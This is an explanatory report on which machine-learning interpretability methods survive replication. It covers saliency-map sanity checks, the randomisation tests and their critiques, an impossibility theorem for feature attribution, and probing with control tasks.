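# Forecasting which interpretability methods will survive replication

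## What it means for an interpretability method to survive replication

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the network learns, and nobody can read those rules directly from its internal numbers. An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained network and returns a claim about what it represents or how it computes. The claim might be a picture marking the pixels that mattered for a classification, or a statement that a pattern of internal numbers represents "this sentence is false".

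Several methods became popular before later work showed that they established less than their inventors had thought. Well-documented cases include saliency maps (which mark the important parts of an input), probing (training small classifiers on a network's internals), contrast-consistent search (looking for how a model represents truth, without using labelled examples) and steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal state). To judge whether a careful reader could have recognised these weaknesses before other people spent years on the methods, we need some vocabulary and a fairly strict definition of "could have".

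### Activations, directions and baselines

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. In real language models, an activation has hundreds or thousands of entries.

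Suppose each activation had only three entries. A researcher runs film reviews through the network and finds that the activations average (3, 1, 2) for favourable reviews and (1, 1, 0) for hostile ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0, 2). This difference is a direction, a vector in activation space that the researcher takes to stand for a concept, here a favourable opinion. To score a new review with activation (2, 5, 3), the researcher multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results: 2×2 + 0×5 + 2×3 = 10. The point halfway between the two averages, (2, 1, 1), scores 6, so any review scoring above 6 counts as favourable. A review with activation (1, 4, 1) scores 4 and counts as hostile.

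Suppose this rule labels 80 reviews out of 100 correctly. If 78 of the 100 happen to be favourable, answering "favourable" every time scores 78, and counting words like "superb" and "dull" might score 83. These simpler procedures are baselines, and a method must beat their scores before its own score counts as evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists missing baselines among the field's recurring faults, along with hand-picked examples and results that shift with seemingly irrelevant settings. It recommends comparing any new method with baselines such as random directions and single neurons.

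A sanity check is a quick test that a method must pass if the claim made for it is true. The best-known one replaces the network's weights with random numbers. A random network has learned nothing about films, so a method that finds "favourable opinion" in it as easily as in the trained one is not detecting anything the trained network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a similar check in neuroscience. In that 2009 study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found "significant" activity in regions of its brain.

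The paper turns the idea into a formal test, which runs the method on the trained network and on B randomised copies, counts the copies that score at least as well as the trained network, adds one, and divides by B + 1. The result is a p-value, a bound on how often chance alone would produce a score that good. With twenty copies, the p-value can fall below the customary 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048. Methods applied after training can be tested without any retraining.

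### Four things that can fail

"Did not replicate" can refer to quite different kinds of failure, and the differences matter for forecasting because each kind has its own test.

A result fails to reproduce when someone reruns the original code on the original data and gets different numbers. The cause is usually missing code or an unreported setting.

Replication means testing the same claim again with new models, data or analysts, and it can fail because the effect doesn't hold on the new models or data. This definition broadly follows the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The Association for Computing Machinery used "replicability" and "reproducibility" the other way round until 2020, when its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced the swap. In an older computing paper, "replicated" may therefore only mean that someone else ran the original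 code.

An effect can replicate even if the paper's interpretation of it is wrong. For example, a method may separate two groups of inputs in every model tested, but the property it detects is not the one named in the paper's title.

Even if everything in the paper is true, the method can still fail on usefulness if a simpler tool does the same job as well or better.

In this report, a method survives if its stated claim still holds after replication and comparison with suitable baselines, because reproduction alone is a weak test.

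A method can pass several replications before it fails. In a hypothetical example, a team claims to have found a direction for difficulty, which lets a small classifier tell from the activation alone whether a question is hard for the model. The classifier is right on 86% of 1,000 exam questions, half of them hard and half easy. A second group reruns the code and also gets 86%. A third group tests three other models on new questions from the same archive and gets 84%, 85% and 88%, so the result has replicated by any ordinary standard.

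Then someone counts the words and finds that the archive's hard questions average 60 words and the easy ones 20. A rule that calls every question above 40 words hard is right 85% of the time. On a new set where hard and easy questions have matching lengths, the classifier's accuracy drops to 52%, barely better than chance. The direction represented length all along, and every replication had the same flaw because they all drew on the same archive.

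If the classifier had instead stayed at 80% on the matched set, the interpretation would have passed that test, but we still wouldn't have known whether the direction was useful. Few people need the direction if asking the model "how sure are you?" predicts its errors 90% of the time.

Something close to the invented case happens with real networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers trained a classifier on the activations of each layer of BERT, a much-studied language model, to tell favourable from hostile film reviews. The classifiers beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The researchers then repeated the experiment on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The effect was real and large compared with guessing, but the interpretation that BERT's training produced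 it fails.

Some claims partly survive the same test. When the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from another model's activations, much of the geographic information was already in the input representations of the place names, before the first layer. But the last layers of the trained model still gave clearly better predictions than layers with random weights. The claim therefore survives in a weaker form, which is probably a more common outcome than complete failure.

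Interpretations can also fail because a rival fits equally well. The paper illustrates this with a toy network. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output still equals X, and reports that A is the mechanism. Another switches off A and reports B. Both results will replicate every time. Only a different experiment shows that each account is incomplete. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the account that mentions only B cannot predict.

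Replication is difficult partly because it is unclear what counts as the same claim in a different network. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads, components that move information between words, and focused on those that attend to the immediately preceding word. Trott compared Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training, after about 1,000 steps, or two billion words and word fragments, but their position in the network varied much more. A paper that reports such a head forming early in training could easily add that it sits in layer 3, and that detail may not replicate even though the early timing replicates well. The National Academies note that a failed replication sometimes reveals an unknown source of variation,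 and that replication is often a matter of degree, so a forecaster has to decide in advance how much of a claim must hold.

### The problem of hindsight

The flaw in the difficulty classifier looks obvious once people know about the word count, and they can easily conclude that the team was careless and that any sensible reader would have caught it.

In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff reported that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, and are largely unaware of doing so. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this finding, with 890 participants and a difference of 0.60 standard deviations between the groups, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. In the experiment closest to the present problem, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had people read the designs of scientific experiments,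 and those who also learned a result judged it more likely than those who did not. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists only one replication of that experiment, which succeeded, with 608 participants and a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. This is reason enough to distrust anyone's memory of having predicted a failure.

Putting a date on the evidence is a better safeguard than trying to feel less clever. Each piece of evidence against a method then goes into one of three classes.

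- *Visible* evidence stood in the original paper, or follows from its formulas. A reader needed patience and perhaps a pencil.
- *Obtainable* evidence required an experiment that nobody had run, but the test was already known, and the models and data were within reach.
- *Later* evidence depended on models, data or ideas that did not yet exist.

A failure counts as forecastable only if the evidence for it was visible or obtainable. If the difficulty paper printed the average question lengths in an appendix, the warning was visible. If it did not, but the archive was public, the warning was obtainable with an afternoon's work. If the direction had passed every such test and then disappeared in a new type of model two years later, the evidence would be later, and it would be unfair to blame the early enthusiasts for missing it.

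The salmon case falls under obtainable evidence. The error came from testing many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and statisticians had published corrections well before 2009.

Whether a control experiment was already "known" will sometimes be arguable. If a similar experiment in any science were enough, nearly every control would count, so the standard has to be a written description that a researcher could have followed at the time. Which tests count also depends on when the method is chosen. A test that first appeared in 2018 counts for someone choosing a method in 2019 but not for someone choosing in 2016.

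### What a forecast has to state

A usable forecast includes the claim, the test that will decide it, a date and a probability. "This method looks shaky" is not a forecast, because no later result could show it to be wrong.

The hard part is usually stating a claim that an experiment could refute. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) shows how to do this, using neurons that respond selectively to a single feature, such as curves. No experiment could refute the first hypothesis, that such neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function. The second, that researchers will find such neurons, is testable but weak, because finding them doesn't show that the network needs them, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how many would turn up by chance.

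A better version of the hypothesis predicts that deleting the neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts where accuracy will fall and by how much: deleting curve neurons should hurt accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes an alternative hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread over many neurons. A larger loss of accuracy from deleting those directions than from deleting single neurons would support the alternative. Leavitt and Morcos add that testing such a hypothesis is also a sanity check on the method used.

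For the difficulty classifier, a forecast might give a 25% probability that accuracy on questions matched for length will exceed 70% in at least two of the three models from the replication, in a test published by the end of 2027. The threshold prevents a later argument about whether 58% was a success. Without the deadline, the forecast could never be proved wrong. The forecast also needs the date on which it was made, to show what evidence was available, and a rule for what happens if nobody runs the test. Many published claims never get a serious retest, so a forecaster who counts untested claims as survivors will seem better at forecasting than they are. It is cleaner to give the probability on condition that someone runs the test, and to estimate separately whether anyone will.

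### Research taste and written checks

Researchers usually rely on research taste rather than written forecasts of this kind. Research taste is the judgement they use to choose problems, methods and experiments before they know the results. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines it more narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. He says it is hard to acquire because finding out whether an idea was good often takes months of work, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. Garriga-Alonso's *Two rules for good research taste* describes taste as tacit knowledge that people cannot really learn from others without direct experience. As a personal example, Garriga-Alonso describes spending years mastering one mathematical approach to machine learning before understanding why it would not work.

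A stranger can apply a written check, but not another researcher's taste. For example, a professor and a first-year student will get much the same answer if they each run a method on a network with random weights and compare the scores. A written check also has a publication date, so anyone can establish afterwards who could have used it. Taste leaves no such record unless the researcher writes down their predictions.

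The boundary between taste and checks is not sharp. Garriga-Alonso also suggests distrusting research directions that demand a lot of mathematics and offer promise instead of impressive results. This rule is partly a check, but two readers could disagree about what counts as impressive. Checks also require taste, because one could test whether the difficulty classifier relies on length, vocabulary, subject, punctuation or many other features, and there is no written rule for which to try first. The person who thought of counting words had either good judgement or good luck, and we can't tell which from a single case.

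## Saliency maps: image explanations that barely depended on the model

If a classifier labels a photograph "bird", a saliency map of that decision might be bright over the bird and dark over the branch. By 2018 researchers had proposed more than a dozen ways to compute such maps, and they judged the results largely by eye, considering a map good if it highlighted the bird.

A saliency map is meant to show which pixels a trained network relied on. If it does, an untrained network should give a different map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, and for some widely used methods the map hardly changed.

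### How to compute a saliency map

An image enters the network as a list of pixel values, x, and the network returns a score S for a class such as "bird". The simplest map is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The gradient at each pixel is the rate at which the bird score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient maps look grainy. Saturation can also hide pixels that matter a lot, because the gradient can be close to zero once the score has levelled off.

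Gradient times input tries to reduce both problems by multiplying each entry by the pixel's own value:

E(x) = x × ∂S/∂x

Integrated gradients starts from a reference image x′, usually black, and fades it step by step into the real image. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the real image and the reference:

E(x) = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα

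The entries of this map add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

Guided Backpropagation changes the way the gradient travels. A computer finds gradients by working backwards from the score, layer by layer. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. On the way back, the ordinary gradient stops at any unit that was off, and Guided Backpropagation also stops every negative signal. With f for a unit's activation and R for the signal coming back, the rule is:

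R_new = R if R > 0 and f > 0, otherwise 0

Suppose signals of 2, −3 and 4 arrive at three units, the third of which is off. The ordinary gradient passes on 2, −3 and 0, while Guided Backpropagation also drops the negative signal and passes on 2, 0 and 0. Its maps are clean and sharp, but they don't show the derivative of the score.

GradCAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids A¹, A², and so on, each responding to some visual pattern. It gives each grid a weight, the average gradient of the score over the grid's Z positions, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

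αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏ, and E = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ)

GradCAM produces a blurry patch. Guided GradCAM adds pixel-level detail by multiplying that patch by a Guided Backpropagation map. SmoothGrad, another common variant, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the same image.

### An example with two pixels

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the gradient with a model small enough to check by hand, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose input is a two-pixel image. The gradient is (w₁, w₂). With weights (3, 0), the output depends only on the first pixel, and the gradient is (3, 0). Changing the weights to (0, 3) makes the output depend only on the second pixel, and the gradient becomes (0, 3).

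Now take the input (1, 0), a white pixel next to a black one. Gradient times input gives (3, 0) for the first set of weights and (0, 0) for the second. The second model depends entirely on the second pixel, yet the map is blank there. It would be blank for any weights at all, because a black pixel multiplies its gradient by zero. Integrated gradients with a black reference gives the same answer, since the gradient of a linear model is constant along the path. (The paper's derivation has a stray factor of one half, which doesn't affect the argument.)

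A black pixel adds nothing to this model's score, so zero, shown as a blank, is the correct value for its contribution. But a user looking at the picture may well want to know what the model is sensitive to, and the blank is a poor guide to that.

For an image of a handwritten digit in white strokes on black, gradient times input is zero across the background for every possible network, so the nonzero values can only appear in the shape of the digit. Random weights will give some stroke pixels positive values and others negative values, but a picture that shows only the size of each value hides the difference in sign.

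### Randomising the weights

The parameter randomisation test begins with a map from the trained network. The experimenter replaces the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and computes the map again. Then the experimenter randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others as trained, which helps to locate the layers a map depends on.

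For photographs, they used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a plain multi-layer network, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

The study compared maps using three measures. Spearman correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels by importance, and the study computed it once with signs and once on absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The third measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the direction of edges. As a calibration, the study compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All the average similarities fell within 0.002 of zero, so a high score does mean that two maps have something in common.

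The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as more of the network's weights were randomized. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change on any architecture or dataset, no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation also produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a hand X-ray for a network trained to estimate bone age and for the same network with random weights.

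With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute values of the maps stayed highly correlated with the originals. But when signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A viewer would probably miss this large change in the maps.

Whether GradCAM passes also depends on the measure. For Inception v3, its SSIM curve is at the top of the plot with those for Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, so by SSIM alone it was among the methods whose maps changed least.

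### Training on shuffled labels

In the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained each network until it got more than 95% of these random labels right. A network can only do this by memorising the labels, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan looked the same whether the network had been trained on real or random diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

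Gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and the GradCAM patches became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly here, but it still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily accept its map as sensible. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again kept the shape of the digit, but the signs of their importance values changed.

Overall, the paper passes gradients and GradCAM and fails Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM.

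### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector highlights sharp changes in an image's brightness without any training or model. Adebayo and colleagues put its output next to the saliency maps, and the two look strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The edge detector is a baseline in the previous section's sense, so a map that looks no better than its output gives no evidence about the network.

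A network's gradients can outline the edges in an image even if its weights are random. The paper shows why for a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights whose corresponding ReLUs are on. Only nine ReLUs depend on each pixel, so the gradient can take at most 2⁹ = 512 values. In a patch of even sky, every pixel has the same pattern of active ReLUs and therefore the same gradient. Near an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, which makes the edge visible in the saliency map. The paper suggests, but doesn't prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

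The main object in a photograph tends to have the most prominent edges, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will see it in either picture.

### When the warnings appeared

The 2018 paper cites several earlier warnings. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that some maps computed by backpropagation look nearly the same whichever neuron they are supposed to explain. In 2017 Ghorbani and colleagues, and separately Kindermans and colleagues, showed how to manipulate saliency maps. This is a different fault, because a map can be easy to manipulate and still depend on the model. The closest earlier result came in 2018, when Nie and colleagues proved that under certain conditions Guided Backpropagation gives the same result for random weights. They concluded that it partly recovers the input image.

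The weakness of gradient times input was visible in its formula from the start, as the two-pixel example shows. The case against Guided Backpropagation, a method from 2014, required an experiment. Someone who adopted it in 2015 had no published test to follow. By 2017, at least the 2016 result was available, and from late 2018 users could follow written instructions for a test that required no retraining.

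### Objections to the tests

The 2018 verdicts met serious criticism. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the test measures how much an explanation depends on the model, but neither side denies that explanations should depend on it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between trained and random networks' saliency maps to the test images. An MNIST image contains only a single digit. A trained network should attend to the digit, and a random network that forms any reasonable representation of the image will respond to it too, so the two maps agree because both correctly highlight the digit. The same may hold for ImageNet, where the labelled object usually sits alone in the centre.

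They put this in causal terms. The task influences the trained model, and it also influences which images the test uses, so it confounds the comparison. Their remedy is to average over tasks. With M_t for a model trained on task t and M′ for a random one, the effect of training on the map of image x is:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [E(x; M_t) − E(x; M′)] × Pr(task = t | image = x)

The 2018 test is the special case that includes only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld built artificial tasks in which a trained network has to rely on an unusual part of the image. In one, half the digits are missing their lower part, and the network must identify which ones. In another, each image contains a digit and a shape, and one network is trained to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso with a baboon, and made the correct label depend only on the espresso.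 Their fine-tuned network reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs, and its maps highlighted only the espresso, whereas maps from a random network highlighted both objects. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on all these tasks.

It is therefore too strong to say that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. But the evidence consists of example pictures without similarity scores, which is a poor response to a paper about how unreliable it is to judge such pictures by eye. Someone debugging a classifier of single-object photographs who sees a highlighted bird still cannot tell whether training affected the highlighting.

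Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the randomisation test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Their argument starts from an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they replaced the 30 highest-rated patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation was much better than gradients or integrated gradients at identifying patches that mattered to the classifier, even though it had failed the randomisation test.

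They trace part of the contradiction to SSIM. For two maps A and B, one of its factors is:

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. A method that returned pure noise would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity may be only noise.

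The other part of the explanation is that the procedure randomises layers from the top down, so the lower layers stay as trained for most of it. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. By the paper's theorem, if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising a single layer may barely change the output, so the map should stay nearly the same in those cases.

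Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but cannot rank the methods that pass. They also report that Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in a 2018 reply that integrated gradients passes if one keeps the signs. This agrees with the 2018 paper's own signed correlations. The disagreement is over whether to judge a map by its numbers or by the picture people see.

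Their argument only partly answers the case against Guided Backpropagation. It explains why a good map might still resemble the original while the lower layers are intact, but by the end of the 2018 cascade every weight was random, and Guided Backpropagation's maps still had not changed. Its success under occlusion should also be compared with an edge detector's, because blurring the outline of the main object would probably lower most classifiers' scores.

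Occlusion tests are also flawed, because their ranking of methods depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the highlighted pixels (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024, *Back to the Baseline*). In a linear model, for example, setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, so gradient times input gives the best order of removal. Adding random noise instead changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the plain gradient does best. The rankings shifted in the same way in a test of more than 15 methods on a real image classifier, using over 2,000 images. A related test, which inserts the highlighted pixels into an empty image, gives more stable rankings, but 80% of its score comes from images unlike anything the network saw in training.

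### Repairing the randomisation test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues accept most of the criticism and change the procedure. One of their two versions randomises the network's layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise in the map. Gradient-based methods then score worse, because their maps look more similar before and after randomisation, while Guided Backpropagation's score hardly changes. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrinks from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. These small changes suggest that noise accounts for only a modest part of the differences between methods.

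The other version drops similarity altogether. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, using the entropy ξ of a histogram of its values:

score = (ξ of random network's map − ξ of trained network's map) / ξ of trained network's map

A faithful saliency map should become more disordered when the network does. Hedström and colleagues scored ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method ranked first on all four, and none produced maps that became as disordered as a random map.

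### An impossibility theorem

Passing a randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the network. Users usually want to know something more specific, such as whether the score would rise if a certain feature increased. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large class of methods cannot guarantee an answer.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP, which is popular for tables of data, divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory.

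A model with a single input is enough to show the problem. Both f(x) = x² − x and g(x) = x − x² output 0 at x = 1 and at the reference x = 0, so completeness forces the attribution at x = 1 to be 0 for each. But f has slope 1 there and g has slope −1. A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell the two models apart, whereas the plain gradient distinguishes them.

The general result concerns a user who must decide between two possible behaviours near a point, say "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of recognising one behaviour, and specificity the worst-case probability of recognising the other. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, a total of 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method:

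specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Therefore, no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better total than the coin. The proof generalises the example by showing that, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both. This requires a class of models flexible enough to behave differently away from the point of interest, as ordinary neural networks are, and a reference that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood under study.

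A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether real training produces such awkward models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, another local method, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where the features were single pixels, every method was near chance.

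The theorem leaves room for some methods to work. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always succeeds for small enough changes to the input. They also show that a user can detect a dependence by querying the model many times. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 queries do so more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore overstates the theorem by describing it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

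The theorem dates from 2022, but readers could have worked out the one-input counterexample by hand from the formula for integrated gradients, which was published in 2017. By the previous section's standard, this was a visible warning, although it didn't reveal the full extent of the problem.

### Whether researchers now run the tests

Many people who propose new saliency methods test them by randomising the model's weights. In 2025, *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* and *Beyond Output Faithfulness* all applied cascading randomisation to their own maps and reported that the maps broke down as they should. We can't tell from these examples what share of new methods gets tested, and a method's inventors have some freedom in how hard they make the test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently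 Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten layers and used 32 images and one random seed.

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) report an unfavourable result for their own method, SplitLRP. When they randomised the last three feed-forward layers of a classifier, the SplitLRP maps stayed almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of about 1.00, while the correlation for plain gradient maps fell to 0.42. Given the criticism of 2022, this difference is hard to interpret, because only the top layers were randomised and the graininess of gradient maps could alone explain part of their fall. Randomising the whole network would be a more conclusive test.

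The result still depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one type of map appeared to fail clearly by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 after full randomisation. But the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The paper concludes that cosine similarity is unreliable on its own for smooth maps with no negative values.

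Researchers have also applied the tests beyond ordinary photographs. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) tested integrated gradients using five random copies of a weather model, with comparisons between the random copies and with the raw input as controls. Integrated gradients passed for a hurricane forecast and 100 others. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) tested maps of diseased leaves and found that SmoothGrad depended substantially on the image instead of the trained classifier. SmoothGrad had passed the 2018 tests, but that result did not carry over to the new model and task. Saini and Manikandan note that most studies in that field still rely on inspecting pictures.

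The pattern is similar in genetics. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract the methods of 3,575 papers that applied interpretability tools to genomic data between 2010 and 2025, and checked 100 of the extractions by hand. They found that 86% of the papers used a single method and nearly half validated it by visual inspection. Most reported one to three successes, typically without saying how many cases the researchers had examined. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that about 0.7% of explainable AI papers test their explanations with people.

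To measure what this habit can hide, Zhou and colleagues also trained models to predict the binding of five proteins that attach to DNA at known sites, then checked whether five attribution methods highlighted those sites. All five methods did reasonably well for one protein with a long, distinctive site. For two others, the highlighted stretch almost never overlapped the true site, although it was still easy to find individual sequences where the map looked perfect.

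## Probing: what a classifier trained on activations can show

Researchers use probing to find out what information a network's layers contain. To test for tense, for example, they collect activations for past-tense and present-tense sentences and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new sentences, they conclude that the network represents tense.

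Probing became one of the most widely used ways to study language models, but researchers often concluded more than their probes' accuracy justified. They also did this with probes built to detect lies. Probes have still been useful for some purposes, and Google has added them to its production Gemini models.

### Training and scoring a probe

Several groups introduced linear probes independently in 2016. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used them on image networks. Their probe is:

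p = softmax(Wh + b)

h is the activation, and W and b are the probe's weights, which produce one score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b to give the correct classes high probabilities, without changing the network. With two classes, the probe reduces to a single direction, like the one computed earlier for film reviews, but chosen by training. Accuracy on inputs left out of training measures how well the probe works.

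Alain and Bengio attached probes along the length of ResNet-50, a deep network trained on ImageNet, and had each probe predict the class of the image. The error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output. A probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract information from a layer. The deeper layers can't hold more information about the image, because no layer can add information that the layer before it lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by printing a photograph of a lion as a page of computer code, which contains everything in the photograph but in a form that nobody could quickly recognize as a lion.

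The paper that popularised probes also tested them on a small digit-recognition network before training it. A probe on the raw pixels got 8% of the digits wrong, while a probe on the later, still random layers got only 2% wrong. These results already showed that a probe can score well on an untrained network.

### Three explanations for a high score

Suppose a probe predicts tense with 90% accuracy from the activations of a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The network may use tense to make that judgement, or it may encode tense without using it. It is also possible that the activations do little more than identify the words, and the probe has learned from its own labelled examples that "walked" is past and "walks" is present.

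The probe could be 90% accurate in all three cases. Telling them apart takes other experiments, most of which researchers published between 2018 and 2020.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be a verb and "ran" always a comma. No network could have learned these tags from language, so a probe can only score well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define:

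selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018. The multilayer probes in the table have one hidden layer between the activation and the answer, which lets them learn more complicated rules.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
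| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorise nearly all of the random labels. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular technique for keeping probes simple, did not reliably help. Linear probes were much more selective, but a linear probe still learned 71% of a random tagging, so it can also memorise a lot.

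Selectivity can also change how we read a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second at parts of speech, and here too the linear probe scored higher on the first (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%). An untrained network running on the same word vectors reached 96.3%, so accuracy alone shows little benefit from training. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network, 26.0 for the first layer and 31.4 for the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes on the untrained network and the first layer rely more on recognising individual words, which are harder to identify in the second layer.

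Other papers accepted the need for controls but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags do not behave like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it must always have the same tag, so the best possible solver simply memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse score. As with randomisation tests for saliency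 maps, low selectivity is a good reason for suspicion, but a ranking by selectivity is hard to interpret.

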